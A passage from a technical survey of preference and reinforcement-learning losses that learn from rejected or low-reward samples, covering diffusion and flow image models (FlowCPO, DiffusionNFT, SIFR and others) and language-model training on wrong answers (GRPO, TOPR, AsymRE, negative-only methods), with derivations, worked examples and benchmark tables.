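$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta^w + \min(\Delta^l, \kappa)]\big) + \mathrm{SmoothL1}\big(\max(\Delta^l-\kappa,\,0)\big),$$

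with $\kappa = 0.02$. Up to a rise of 0.02, the loss works like Diffusion-DPO. Beyond that the first term ignores the rejected error, and the second, which is quadratic for small excesses, pulls it back.

Rho and colleagues needed the cap because uncapped training was unstable, and their choice of $\beta = 1$ suggests why. With such a small coefficient, the logistic function is nearly straight over the range that matters, so the loss behaves much like the unbounded difference of errors. After a rise of 0.02, the weight has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.495. It would still be 0.27 after a rise of 1, which is as large as the whole error of a model that always predicts zero noise.

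Rho and colleagues train in rounds, and the cap applies to each round separately because each takes the previous round's model as its reference. The rejected image's error could therefore rise by a total of 0.2 over ten rounds. They also clipped gradients and averaged the weights over time. They report better stability with all these measures combined, but do not report how much of the improvement came from the cap.

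This capped DPO was a baseline for PrefPI, whose loss has no negative term. One branch of PrefPI's network learns from the preferred movements and another from all successful ones, both by ordinary regression. When the robot acts, PrefPI contrasts the two branches by moving from the second's prediction towards the first's and well past it. With the same number of labels, PrefPI changed the robot's behaviour more than DPO did in all three simulated tasks that asked for unusual movements, though the cap may have held DPO back. Going past the preferred prediction also has risks. In one of those tasks, PrefPI's success rate fell to about 30%.

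### Giving each error a finite target

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, adapt the PRO loss of Guo and colleagues to flow-matching models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The implicit reward $r$ of a movement is $\beta/2$ times the fall in its error relative to the reference model. For a preferred movement with reward $r_w$ and a rejected one with $r_l$, the loss is

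$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l) \;-\; \tfrac12\sum_{r\in\{r_w,\,r_l\}}\big[\log\sigma(r)+\log\sigma(-r)\big].$$

The first part is DPO. The second pulls each reward towards zero and comes from PRO's artificial ties with the "hyper response", which stands for everything outside the pair. For continuous movements, two exact points have zero probability, so everything else has probability one under any model, and the hyper response's reward is exactly zero.

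The loss is lowest at $r_w = 0.76$ and $r_l = -0.76$, where its derivatives are zero. At this minimum, the rejected movement's error is about $1.5/\beta$ above its original value, and training lowers the error if it rises further.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues also add a supervised term, which lets us see what each part does. They tested the versions after one round of training on a task in which a two-armed robot packs cosmetics. The unfamiliar positions are those where no object appeared during the original training.

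| Loss | Success, familiar positions | Success, unfamiliar positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and supervised term | 87% | 70% |
| Supervised term only | 90% | 75% |
| PRO | 88% | 81% |
| PRO and supervised term | 94% | 91% |

Under plain DPO, the reward of the preferred movements fell to around −100, although it stayed above that of the rejected movements. The supervised term prevented this drop, but the reward of the rejected movements still fell without limit. The resulting robot was no better than one trained without rejected movements, and possibly a little worse. With the finite target, training on the same rejected movements helped, mostly in unfamiliar positions.

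This is the clearest evidence so far that the rejected error itself needs a limit. It is in tension with Du and colleagues' claim that a supervised term implicitly controls both errors. Both can hold for their own models, because a supervised term affects the rejected sample only through shared parameters, and how much it restrains that sample will vary with the network and the data. But the robot results come from one task, and the reference is again updated after each round, so the target applies only within a single round.

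### Does the push need to fade?

Linear-DPO, with its clipped linear weight, takes the opposite view of the logistic function: that it fades before the model has learned fine detail.

The update that raises the rejected image's error never fades, for two reasons. First, a well-separated pair still gets a small minimum weight, and because the gradient of a squared error grows with the distance from the target, even a small constant weight lets that distance grow exponentially. Second, the reference model follows the trained one, and as it catches up, the measured gap shrinks and the weight climbs back towards its maximum. Stability therefore has to come from the cap on the weight, the regression on the preferred image, which is equally persistent, and a limited number of small steps. These can be enough in practice, but the loss still has no minimum.

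*FlowCPO* also does without the logistic weight, but gives the rejected image a finite target. Let $v$ be the trained model's velocity and $v_{\text{old}}$ that of a slowly updated copy. The method builds two further velocities from them,

$$v^{+} = (1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + b\,v, \qquad v^{-} = (1+b)\,v_{\text{old}} - b\,v,$$

where $b$ is a positive constant. Moving $v$ away from the copy moves $v^+$ the same way and $v^-$ the opposite way. Training fits $v^+$ to the preferred images and $v^-$ to the rejected ones, both by ordinary regression, with a weight $\lambda$ on the second. Since both terms are squared errors with positive weights, the loss can't be negative.

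Written in terms of $v$, the rejected term for a target $u_l$ is

$$\lambda b^2\,\Big\|\,v - \Big(v_{\text{old}} + \frac{v_{\text{old}}-u_l}{b}\Big)\Big\|^2.$$

It pulls $v$ towards a point on the opposite side of the copy from the rejected target. When $v$ still equals $v_{\text{old}}$, the pull points directly away from the rejected target, as in signed regression. But it weakens as $v$ approaches that point, and reverses if $v$ passes it.

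Trained on pairs that the original model had generated, *FlowCPO* scored 0.84 on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the right objects, and 0.87 on rendering legible text. The DPO version for flow models scored 0.81 and 0.74. With pairs from elsewhere, *FlowCPO* had the best GenEval score, but training on the preferred images alone did better on several reward measures.

But a lower bound on the loss doesn't limit how far the model can drift, because the copy keeps moving. The next table shows this for the earlier example of a single input, where the preferred target is 1 and the rejected target is −1. It lists the model's prediction after each round when $b = 1$ and both the model and the copy start at 0. We assume that in each round the model reaches the minimum of its loss and the copy then catches up completely.

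| Rounds | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 2.11 | 3 | 4.11 |
| 10 | 2.95 | 10 | 50 |

With a fixed copy, the prediction would stop at 1 in all three columns. With a moving copy, it settles at 3 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and grows without limit for the other two. Signed regression gives the same outcomes with weights of −0.5, −1 and −2 on the rejected target. Each round's loss has a minimum, but that minimum moves from round to round. Updating the copy slowly delays this drift, so a short run with a moderate $\lambda$ can end long before the drift does harm.

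The disagreement with Linear-DPO is therefore narrow. Both methods do without a vanishing weight, and neither limits the total drift once the reference moves. They differ in whether the push stops at some point within a given reference's range. Saturation is a poor substitute for a stopping point, because it can end learning from a useful pair at a gap of 0.002 and still let both errors rise together. Linear-DPO's objection that the weight fades too early is also partly an objection to the choice of $K$. At $K = 250$, the same fading would begin at a gap ten times as wide, which would allow the model to learn more detail but also allow more damage.

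## How can flow models learn from low-reward samples without diverging?

A flow model can also learn from its own output instead of fixed preference pairs. In each round of online training, the model generates a batch of images, typically 24 for each of 48 prompts, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. Each image's advantage $A$ is its score minus the average for its prompt, usually divided by a standard deviation, so below-average images have negative advantages. The model trains on the batch, and the updated model generates the next one.

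Signed regression weights each image's squared error by the image's advantage $A$. This loss has no minimum at noisy inputs where the average advantage $m$ is negative. Several recent methods keep the negative weights and add a term that pulls the model towards a reference model.

### Why not use positive weights only?

Suppose a model is trained on images weighted by their reward $r$, which is always positive, and fits the reweighted images exactly. Each round then multiplies an image's probability by $r$, up to a constant, and $k$ rounds multiply it by $r^k$. If two images start out equally common and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the first is 194 times as common after 50 rounds and about 38,000 times as common after 100. Liao and colleagues, who developed SIFR, give this as one reason repeated reweighting collapses. Their other reason is that positive weights give the model no information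 about what to avoid.

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an image model's rewards collapsed almost at once when it was trained without the negative part of the loss. Concentration alone should reduce variety but not reward, because exact reweighting raises the average reward in every round.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionART*, offer an explanation that fits this better. Let $u$ be the target velocity, $\bar u$ its average over all the generated images that could have produced the noisy input $z$, and $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the velocity of the model that generated them. With weights $w$, the first update at $z$ is proportional to

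$$\mathbb{E}[w\,(u - v_{\mathrm{ref}}) \mid z] = \mathrm{Cov}(w, u \mid z) + \mathbb{E}[w \mid z]\,(\bar u - v_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The covariance moves the prediction towards the targets of the better images. The second term does not depend on which images are better. It would be zero if the model's velocity always matched the average velocity implied by its own images, but in practice the two differ.

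Positive weights have a positive average at every input, so they always pull the model towards $\bar u$. This effectively retrains the model on its own imperfect output, and the errors may build up over many rounds. Advantages average to zero, so the second term partly cancels across inputs. Suppose the gap $\bar u - v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same at two equally common inputs, where the average advantages are 0.6 and −0.6. The signed weights multiply the gap by 0.6 and −0.6, which cancel, while the positive weights $(1+A)/2$ multiply it by 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1.

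Wan and colleagues found that training collapsed with either the positive or the negative half of DiffusionNFT's loss alone, but the model learned well with both. This supports their explanation, although it doesn't measure how much the gap alone harms training.

### DiffusionNFT's two branches

DiffusionNFT (the last three letters stand for negative-aware fine-tuning) uses the same two velocities as *FlowCPO*, $v^{\pm} = v_{\mathrm{ref}} \pm b\,(v - v_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $v$ is the trained model's velocity. It clips the advantage to lie between −1 and 1, and then splits each image between the two branches:

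$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1+A}{2}\,\|v^{+} - u\|^2 + \frac{1-A}{2}\,\|v^{-} - u\|^2.$$

The loss has a positive and a negative branch, and each image's reward determines how much weight each branch gets. The best images train only the positive branch, the worst train only the negative one, and average images train both equally. Neither weight is ever negative, so the loss can't fall below zero.

Liao and colleagues show that this loss nevertheless contains signed regression. Write $d = v - v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the drift and $h = u - v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model's error. The errors of the two branches are then $bd - h$ and $-bd - h$, and expanding the squares gives

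$$\mathcal{L} = b^2\|d\|^2 - 2bA\; d\cdot h + \|h\|^2.$$

The signed loss $bA\|v-u\|^2$ equals $bA\|d-h\|^2$, which contains the same middle term. The two losses therefore differ only in the coefficient of $\|d\|^2$ and in a constant:

$$\mathcal{L} = bA\,\|v-u\|^2 + b(b-A)\,\|v-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2 + \text{const}.$$

The second term pulls the model towards its reference, most strongly for the worst images. The table shows the coefficients of the two terms.

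| Advantage | b = 1: signed error | b = 1: pull | b = 0.1: signed error | b = 0.1: pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | −0.1 | 0.11 |

In every row the two coefficients add up to $b^2$, so the loss has a constant positive curvature of $2b^2$ in $v$ whatever the advantages are. Its minimum is at

$$v = v_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{b}\,\mathbb{E}[A\,(u - v_{\mathrm{ref}}) \mid z].$$

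For example, suppose the reference velocity is 0, and two equally likely images have targets of 1 and −1 and advantages of 1 and −1. The loss is lowest at a predicted velocity of 1 when $b = 1$ and 10 when $b = 0.1$. Zheng and colleagues found values of $b$ near 1 stable, and sometimes used 0.1 to raise the reward faster.

### Why the reference has to lag behind

The pull has no effect while the model equals its reference, because $d$ is zero. The first update after copying the model into the reference is therefore pure signed regression. If training copies the model into the reference after every update, the pull never has any effect.

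This fits DiffusionNFT's ablations. Zheng and colleagues update the reference as a moving average, which keeps a fraction of the old parameters after each round. When they kept none, rewards rose quickly at first, but training then became unstable. When they kept 90%, progress was slow. Results were best when the fraction started small and grew during training. Wan and colleagues point out that the right schedule depends on the task. The fraction normally rises to 0.5, but training a model to render text needed a maximum of 0.999.

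In DiffusionNFT, the lagging copy also generates the images, which could be the real reason it helps. Wan and colleagues tested this by removing the pull towards the lagging copy while still using it to generate images, and training collapsed. They then dropped the moving average and made two updates per batch, so the second update pulled the model back towards its state before the first. This run didn't collapse while they observed it, but it learned 15 times more slowly.

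The slowdown comes from the penalty's effect on the network's parameters. In the second update, its pull on the outputs was 9.4 times weaker than the push from the rewards, but its gradient on the parameters was 4.9 times larger. Wan and colleagues suggest that the reward pushes from different samples largely cancel, while the pulls add up. A penalty that is small at each input can therefore dominate training.

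In another DiffusionNFT ablation, giving more weight to inputs with little noise made training collapse, while giving more weight to noisy inputs made it more stable. This fits the analysis of signed regression, since the average advantage is most negative at nearly clean versions of bad images.

Even a lagging reference limits the drift only for a while, as in the *FlowCPO* example with fixed images. In online training, the model generates new images each round. If it overshoots, the next images are worse, and their lower rewards can correct it. But this works only for flaws that lower the reward model's score.

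### RAM and Advantage Weighted Matching

Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, (RAM) start from the same aim as reinforcement learning for language models, which is to maximise reward minus a KL penalty. They derive an ordinary regression onto the target

$$v_{\mathrm{pre}} + \eta A\,(u - v_{\mathrm{copy}}),$$

where $v_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the velocity of the original pretrained model, $v_{\mathrm{copy}}$ is a frozen copy of the current model's prediction, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the reward. RAM matches the exact solution only to first order in the reward, so the match is close only when rewards are small. Liao and colleagues report values of 100 and 1,000 for $\eta$, so the theory gives little assurance about where these runs end up.

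*Advantage Weighted Matching* (AWM; Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses the signed loss more openly. It multiplies the advantage $A$ by a ratio that estimates how much more likely the image has become, and adds a penalty with coefficient $c$ for drifting from a moving average of the model. The ratio's denominator is a frozen copy of its numerator, so the ratio always equals 1, but its gradient still lowers the squared error on good images and raises it on bad ones. Because the ratio is constant, the reward part of the printed loss is always $-A$, and you can't tell from its value whether the errors are diverging.

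Liao and colleagues write the gradients of all these methods in the same form. The table leaves out a factor in AWM that depends on the noise level.

| Method | Signed error | Pull to a recent copy | Pull to the original model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | bA | b(b − A) | 0 | b² |
| RAM | ηA | −ηA | 1 | 1 |
| AWM | A | c | 0 | A + c |
| SIFR | A | λ, adjusted during training | 0 | A + λ |

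The sum determines the curvature while the references stay fixed. It is always positive for DiffusionNFT and RAM. For AWM with the usual $c = 1$, it is negative for any image whose reward is more than one standard deviation below average. Xue and colleagues found that training with $c = 3$ was also stable, but it was slower and reached a lower score. They generate images with the current model and use the moving average only for the penalty. Generating images from the moving average as well gave a slightly lower score, which agrees with Wan and colleagues' finding that the pull toward the moving average is what matters.

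RAM's curvature is positive only while the copy inside the target stays frozen. If training repeats on the same images and the copy catches up with the model each time, the term for the recent copy has no effect, and the remaining curvature is proportional to $1 + \eta m$, where $m$ is the average advantage. With $\eta = 100$, this is negative wherever $m$ is below −0.01, so training again depends on fresh images to prevent divergence.

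The pull towards the original model may still protect aspects of quality that the reward doesn't measure. Bergmeister and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render legible text. All three methods reached 0.96 or 0.97 on that task. On ordinary prompts, however, the model's ImageReward score fell from 0.82 to −0.97 with DiffusionNFT, to −0.85 with AWM and to 0.44 with RAM. The comparison isn't quite even, because only RAM's images used classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that usually improves quality. (It lowered the other two methods' scores on the trained task.)

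### SIFR's drift budget

SIFR keeps the signed loss and limits the drift directly. In each round, it solves

$$\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\big[A\,\|v-u\|^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\|v-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2\big] \le \delta.$$

The reference is a moving average that keeps half of its old parameters after each round, and it also generates the images. The budget $\delta$ is a fixed multiple of the pretrained model's prediction error on its own images. To enforce the budget, SIFR adds $\lambda\|v-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$ to the loss. With $n$ for the average of $A\,u$ at an input, the best prediction is

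$$v = \frac{n + \lambda v_{\mathrm{ref}}}{m + \lambda}, \qquad \text{provided that } m + \lambda > 0.$$

In the earlier one-input example, the targets 1 and −1 had weights 1 and −2, so the total loss was $-v^2 - 6v - 1$. If the reference velocity is 0, the penalty adds $\lambda v^2$.

| Penalty λ | Loss | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −v² − 6v − 1 | maximum at −3 |
| 1 | −6v − 1 | none |
| 2 | v² − 6v − 1 | minimum at 3 |
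| 3 | 2v² − 6v − 1 | minimum at 1.5 |
| 4 | 3v² − 6v − 1 | minimum at 1 |

A penalty just above 1 restores the minimum but puts it very far from 0. A very large penalty would keep the prediction near 0, and the model would hardly learn.

SIFR therefore adjusts $\lambda$ after every round. It measures the drift, smooths it over recent rounds, and changes the logarithm of $\lambda$ in proportion to

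$$\frac{\text{drift}}{\delta} - 1,$$

clipped to lie between −1 and 1. If the drift is 50% over budget, $\log\lambda$ rises by half the maximum step. In the example, a budget of 1 leads to $\lambda = 4$. Starting from $\lambda = 2$, the squared drift is 9, so $\lambda$ rises. Starting from $\lambda = 10$, it is 0.11, so $\lambda$ falls. If $\lambda$ is too small for a minimum to exist, the prediction starts to run away, which uses up the budget and raises $\lambda$ again.

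This protection has two limitations. The budget covers the average drift over all inputs, so a few predictions can move much further. It also applies to the distance from a moving reference, so it limits how fast the model changes rather than how far it can go in total.

At an exact solution, $\lambda$ is at least as large as the magnitude of the most negative advantage. Liao and colleagues point out that, if the reference velocity also matches the average velocity implied by its images, the solution is the same as reweighting the images by $A + \lambda$, which is never negative. The negative weights then affect only how training reaches the solution. Repeating such rounds would still concentrate the model on the highest rewards, so SIFR doesn't solve the loss of variety.

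### How well SIFR works

Liao and colleagues compared SIFR with DiffusionNFT and RAM on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters), FLUX.2 Klein (9 billion) and Cosmos 3 Super Text2Image (64 billion). They trained each model on four rewards: PickScore (a model that predicts which images people prefer), a sum of PickScore and two similar scores, text rendering, and GenEval. The table shows PickScore after 500 rounds and the best GenEval score within 500 rounds.

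| Model | Reward | Before | DiffusionNFT | RAM | SIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | PickScore | 21.78 | 23.26 | 23.56 | 24.47 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | PickScore | 21.82 | 23.68 | 23.95 | 24.69 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | PickScore | 22.27 | 23.92 | 24.14 | 24.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval | 0.652 | 0.972 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | GenEval | 0.809 | 0.971 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
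| Cosmos 3 Super | GenEval | 0.846 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.987 |

SIFR scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and reward. The exception was text rendering with Stable Diffusion 3.5, where DiffusionNFT scored 0.985 and SIFR scored 0.984. Over 2,000 rounds of training on Cosmos 3 Super, both older methods levelled off at a PickScore of about 24.4. SIFR passed that level in roughly a quarter of the rounds they needed and kept improving. RAM collapsed on FLUX.2 Klein after about 300 rounds of training on the summed reward.

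These comparisons come from the paper that introduced SIFR, and retrained baselines can score well below their published results. For example, AWM scored 0.985 on GenEval in Xue and colleagues' experiments but only 0.83 when Bergmeister and colleagues retrained it with fewer prompts per step. The Stable Diffusion 3.5 baselines here look fair, though. RAM's PickScore of 23.56 is close to the 23.67 that Bergmeister and colleagues reported for RAM, their own method, and DiffusionNFT's score is almost the same as the 23.29 they got when they retrained it.

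SIFR's lead is smaller on rewards it didn't train on. On FLUX.2 Klein trained with PickScore alone, SIFR beat DiffusionNFT by a full point on PickScore but scored lower on ImageReward (1.42 against 1.47), so some of its advantage seems to come from fitting PickScore specifically. After training on the summed reward, however, SIFR had the highest ImageReward score on all three models.

In ablations on Stable Diffusion 3.5, signed training collapsed without the drift penalty but was stable with it. Replacing all negative advantages with zero made training collapse with or without the penalty. This is the best evidence that below-average images are useful for training, and it fits Wan and colleagues' explanation that without negative weights, the pulls towards the model's own flawed output no longer cancel.

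On FLUX.2 Klein, the adaptive penalty ended with a higher reward than any of five fixed penalties between 0.01 and 0.5. All five are too small to restore the loss's minimum for nearly clean images with an advantage below −0.5, which would be about 31% of images if rewards follow a normal distribution. A larger fixed penalty might have done better, so this test supports adjusting the penalty but doesn't rule out a well-chosen constant.

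### Removing the gap instead

Wan and colleagues' own method, DiffusionART, avoids using the gap between the model's velocity and the velocity its images imply. For each prompt, it computes the covariance between the rewards and the finished images, which gives one direction from worse images towards better ones. It then shifts the model's velocity in that direction at the noisy states the sampler visited. This update doesn't use the target $u$, so it has no term that multiplies the gap. A second update on each batch pulls the model back more strongly the further it drifts, and a mask guards against overly large changes to the model.

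On HunyuanVideo, a 13-billion-parameter video generator, DiffusionART reached DiffusionNFT's late-stage reward in about one twelfth of the computing time, and its average training reward ended 29% higher. However, one direction per prompt is a crude signal because it can't depend on what a particular half-finished image looks like.

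## Does reinforcement learning on wrong answers meet the same problem?

Reinforcement learning on wrong answers has the same problem if it lowers the log-probability of wrong answers that an older version of the model wrote. Most methods avoid the unbounded loss by using a probability ratio and collecting new answers often, but right answers can still become less likely.

In this kind of training, a language model answers a question, usually in maths or coding, several times, and a program checks the answers. Right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1 or 0. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, computes advantages as the image methods do. It subtracts a baseline, the average reward for the question, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards.

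### Two losses for a wrong answer

Let $k$ be an answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the sampling model, the version that wrote it. For an answer with advantage $A$, training can minimise either

$$-A\log k \qquad\text{or}\qquad -A\,k.$$

The first loss is the advantage times the log-probability, apart from the sign and a constant. For a wrong answer with $A=-1$, the two losses are $\log k$ and $k$. The table also shows how strongly each loss pushes the answer's log-probability down.

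| Ratio k | Log-probability loss | Push | Ratio loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The log-probability loss is gradient ascent, so it has no lower bound. The ratio loss can't go below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely, much like NPO's with $\beta = 1$. If training acts directly on the log-ratio, the ratio takes 6.9 units of time to fall from 1 to 0.001 under the log-probability loss and 999 under the ratio loss.

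GRPO and the older method PPO (proximal policy optimisation) use the ratio loss, usually for each token separately, and also clip it. With the common clipping limit of 0.2, a wrong token contributes no gradient once its probability has fallen below 80% of its original value. A whole answer can still become far less likely, because if each token in a 100-token answer falls to 80% of its original probability, the answer is only $2 \times 10^{-10}$ times as likely as before.

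*ASymPO* (2026) describes another drawback of the log-probability loss. The loss multiplies each advantage by the answer's current log-probability, so a wrong answer that has become unlikely can dominate the total, even though the advantages for a question sum to zero and should balance right and wrong answers. The gradients are unbalanced too, because the gradient on the logits is largest for unlikely tokens.

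### Why fresh answers help

Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 10% when the model writes a batch of 10,000 answers, so it appears about 1,000 times. Training then lowers its probability to 0.01%. If training continues on the old batch, the log-probability loss still pushes the answer down about 1,000 times at full strength. A new batch would contain the answer about once, so the average push would shrink by the same factor as under the ratio loss. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason REINFORCE, the classic method that uses the log-probability gradient, doesn't diverge on fresh samples.

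Fresh sampling also makes penalizing wrong answers equivalent, on average, to rewarding right ones. The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to one, so lowering the total probability of wrong answers by 0.01 raises that of right answers by 0.01. The two objectives therefore differ only by a constant and have the same exact gradient. This is no longer true on old data, where the balance between right and wrong answers affects the final model.

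### Treating right and wrong answers differently

The ratio loss pushes an answer less as its probability falls, which is useful for wrong answers but harmful for right ones. If a right answer has dropped to a thousandth of its original probability, the ratio loss pushes it up with a weight of only 0.001. The log-probability loss would push it up at full strength, and that loss is bounded for right answers.

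Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) therefore combines the two. Right answers have a weight of 1, and wrong ones have a weight of $\min(k, 1)$. The cap matters because the ratio for a long answer is a product of many token ratios and can get very large. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this objective is bounded, and show that any positive lower limit on the weight of wrong answers makes it unbounded again.

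"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" (TOPR) tested this by training Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. The original model wrote 16 solutions to each training problem, and each method trained on these solutions once, without a KL penalty. Plain REINFORCE improved the model at first but then made it worse, until most of its answers were no longer in a valid format. PPO soon stopped improving the model because most answers had moved outside its clipping range. DPO did better, and TOPR did best.

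Ordinary importance sampling, which weights every answer by $k$ without a cap, performed as well as TOPR in the standard setup. But its gradients kept growing, and a limit on gradient size hid the problem. When Le Roux and colleagues raised that limit from 1 to 100 and used data with 60% wrong answers, importance sampling increased the share of bad solutions from 12% before training to 31%, while TOPR still improved the model.

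Wrong answers were also useful. Training on right answers alone was stable but gave clearly lower accuracy. TOPR worked best when right answers made up about 10–20% of the data's effective weight.

### Lowering the baseline

Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) keeps the log-probability loss, even on old data, and weakens the penalties by lowering the baseline. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) derive the outcome of this training when each answer has its own score and a fixed model generates the data.

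Suppose the sampling model answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. A and B are right, with a reward of 1, and C is wrong, with a reward of −1. The average reward is 0.4. Their formula gives these final probabilities:

| Baseline | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline of −1, wrong answers have no weight, so training is supervised learning on right answers. A higher baseline concentrates the model on the most common right answer. Once the baseline reaches the average reward, the model generally ends up giving a single answer, which isn't always the best one when rewards have more than two values.

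AsymRE's loss is still unbounded below in the last two rows, because C has a negative weight and its log-probability goes to minus infinity. The probabilities still converge, so training on an unbounded loss can reach a sensible end point when answers don't share parameters.

In a real network they do, so Arnal and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition problems. They sampled answers from a copy of the model that they updated only every 250 steps. All seven runs collapsed when the baseline was the average reward of eight answers, but training was stable when the baseline was 0.1 lower. Raising the baseline above the average made training collapse sooner.

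This change is small. If half the answers are right, it moves the weights from 1 and −1 to 1.1 and −0.9. If all eight are wrong, each gets a weight of +0.1, so training slightly reinforces them. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that this can help because lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding supervised training on everything the sampling model wrote, which keeps the model close to that data.

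Arnal and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of diversity, since a model that has to answer many kinds of questions can't do well if it concentrates on a few responses. Constantly lowering the probability of unlikely answers could also have damaged shared parameters, as in unlearning by gradient ascent. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

AsymRE also did fairly well in another group's test on old data. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that AsymRE averaged 48.4% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. However, GRPO scored higher on the three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems.

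TOPR's results seem to favor the opposite baseline, one far above the average reward. When half the answers are right and the average reward is zero, giving right answers 10–20% of the weight requires a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8. TOPR can safely give wrong answers much more weight because its penalties fade as an answer becomes unlikely, while AsymRE's don't.

### Training only on wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) went furthest in this direction in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, training only on wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight fresh answers to each. Their loss used the clipped token ratio, so it was bounded for each batch.

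The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first number in each cell is the percentage of problems solved in one attempt (Pass@1), and the second is the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256).

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
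| Right answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Trained only with penalties for wrong answers, the model scored within about two points of the best method on all three benchmarks when given one attempt per problem. With 256 attempts, it matched the untrained model on MATH and AMC23 and led it on AIME by two of 30 problems. The training therefore seems to have preserved the range of problems the model could solve rather than extended it. Training on right answers alone narrowed that range.

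Zhu and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode, which allows long reasoning, turned off. Training only with penalties for wrong answers brought its MATH score to 94.0% at one attempt, close to the 94.5% it achieved with thinking on. Training only with rewards for right answers did not improve the score.

They explain this by what happens to the other tokens when training penalises one. Suppose the model gives a wrong token probability 0.6, the right token 0.3 and a third token 0.1. If it samples the wrong token, a step of size 1 lowers that token's logit by 0.4 and raises the other two by 0.3 and 0.1, in proportion to their probabilities. The new probabilities are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. The right token gains the most because it was already the more probable of the two alternatives.

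The same rule produces the squeezing effect in DPO when the penalised response is already unlikely. This is less common with fresh sampling, because the sampled wrong answers are usually likely under the model. Zhu and colleagues add that the penalty has only a small effect on tokens the model predicts with high confidence, and that the penalties stop once the model stops making mistakes.

This can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones would have the same gradient if we averaged exactly over fresh answers. The differences in the table must come from practical details, such as sampling only eight answers per question, making several updates on each batch, and averaging over tokens.

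### Where penalties alone fail

Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training only on wrong answers. Adding right answers with a weight of 0.1 prevented the decline.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) only partly replicated the original result. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, penalties alone matched DAPO, a variant of GRPO, at 32 attempts. But penalties alone made a version of Qwen already trained on another model's reasoning less capable. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without steadily improving, and the model eventually wrote garbled text. The paper explains that the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones dominated.

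Penalizing wrong answers also teaches a model little about what makes an answer good when there are many ways to be wrong. *EAPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer open-ended questions. A judge model scored the answers at 0.544 after training on negative samples and 0.783 after training on positive ones, although training on negative samples led to better word-overlap scores.

Sometimes only the wrong answers have reliable labels. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few public tests may still be wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that about a fifth of the solutions that passed the public tests on the coding benchmark CodeContests were wrong, as were about two thirds of those that passed on TACO.

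NOPO applies the NPO loss to answers that fail a check and multiplies it by the share of answers to the same question that passed. If two of eight passed, each failed answer has a weight of 0.25. If none passed, the weight is zero, because suppressing all the answers doesn't show the model where the probability should go. The probability might move to new mistakes, which training would then have to suppress.

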